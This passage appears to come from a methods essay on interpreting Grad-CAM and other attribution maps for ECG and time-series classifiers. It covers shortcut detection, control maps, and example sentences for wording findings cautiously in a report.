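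Maps can differ in this way even when all of them are correct. Suppose one filter responds to the R wave and another to the T wave, and their mean activations are equal in every real heartbeat. A network with class weights of (1, 0) and one with weights of (2, −1) would then give the same class score for every heartbeat. The first network's map shows support only at the R wave. The second network's map shows twice as much support there, and evidence against the class at the T wave. Each map correctly describes its own network, but neither pattern is a property of the heart.

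*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) bases a broader argument on such dependencies. It concerns forecasting, where neighbouring values are usually related, and raises two objections to methods that give each value a single score.

One objection is that an early value can seem influential only because it predicts a later one. Suppose the second value, x₂, equals the first value, x₁, plus noise. A forecasting model that outputs x₂ does not use x₁, but one that outputs x₂ − 2x₁ does. When x₁ is higher by 1, the first model's forecast is higher by 1 on average, and the second's is lower by 1. A method that measures only the size of this association gives x₁ the same importance in both models.

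The other objection is that two models can agree on all real data and still have different gradients. If x₂ always equals x₁, for example, the forecasters x₂ and 2x₂ − x₁ make the same predictions on real data, but their gradients with respect to x₁ are 0 and −1. The paper counts this as a failure because, by its criterion, explanations should depend only on how a model behaves on realistic data.

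Whether it is a failure depends on the purpose. The −1 has no meaning for someone who wants to learn about the data, but it matters to someone checking how the model would respond to a faulty sensor, because the two forecasters will disagree as soon as x₁ and x₂ differ.

The paper also overstates its case against SHAP. It argues that SHAP must give credit to an early value that the model ignores, but in its experiment the Kernel SHAP score for that value was 0.00. It does not test Grad-CAM or any classifier. It proposes a table of influences indexed by source variable, target variable and time lag as a remedy, but leaves open how to calculate the entries reliably.

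For a classifier, claims about the network need different evidence from claims about the disease. Training the network several times can show whether a pattern is typical of networks with this design. A claim about the disease needs measurements from patients, such as the QRS measurements that Hicks and colleagues used in their logistic regression.

### Finding shortcuts and forming hypotheses

Grad-CAM is useful when a wrong map does little harm because someone will test what it suggests. Finding shortcuts is the best example. *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals* uses the maps to check whether labels depend on clinically relevant information or on spurious features. If the maps highlight the first time step of every series, as one would hope with the spike that Ibarra and colleagues planted in GunPoint, one can remove that time step and classify the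 series again within minutes.

Colour on an artefact is a good reason to investigate, but colour on the QRS complex doesn't rule out a shortcut. If the shortcut lies within the QRS complex itself, the map may look medically sensible. If it affects the whole signal, as a difference in recording equipment might, the map may be flat.

Maps from a network that has learned nothing are a useful control. Ryu and colleagues also trained a network to predict blood type from ECGs, and its AUROC was 0.501, no better than chance. However, they published maps only for age, sex and body mass index. If the blood-type maps had also highlighted particular waves, readers would have had good reason to be cautious about the other maps.

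Maps can also suggest where to look for a new medical feature. It is reasonable to hypothesize that the downslope of the R wave differs between the sexes, and Hicks and colleagues made this hypothesis specific enough to test. The next steps would be to alter the downslope in otherwise unchanged recordings, then measure it directly in other people.

### Wording a result

A map alone can't fully explain a network's decisions, although MathWorks introduces its ECG example as a way to "understand the classification decisions." A report should claim only what the evidence supports. The first sentence below describes the four-position example, and the others use invented numbers.

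| Evidence | Sentence for the report |
|---|---|
| A signed map from a network with global average pooling and one linear layer | "Position 3 contributed 2.0 to a difference of 2.5 between the WPW and normal scores. The bias contributed 0.5." |
| A map from another architecture, without further tests | "Grad-CAM gave its highest scores near the start of the QRS complex. We did not test whether the prediction depended on this part of the signal." |
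| Replacement of the highlighted stretch | "Replacing the highlighted 60 ms with the average normal beat lowered the probability of WPW from 92% to 35%. Replacing other stretches of the same length lowered it by at most 6 points." |
| Replacement of a blank stretch | "The map showed low scores over the T wave. Replacing the T wave changed the probability by less than 1 point with both replacements." |
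| A change to one property | "Making the delta wave steeper, with the same height and starting point, lowered the probability of WPW to 41%. The prediction therefore depended partly on its slope." |
| Maps for a random sample and several training runs | "In 410 to 437 of 500 randomly chosen WPW recordings, depending on the training run, the QRS complex had the largest total score. The sample includes misclassified recordings." |
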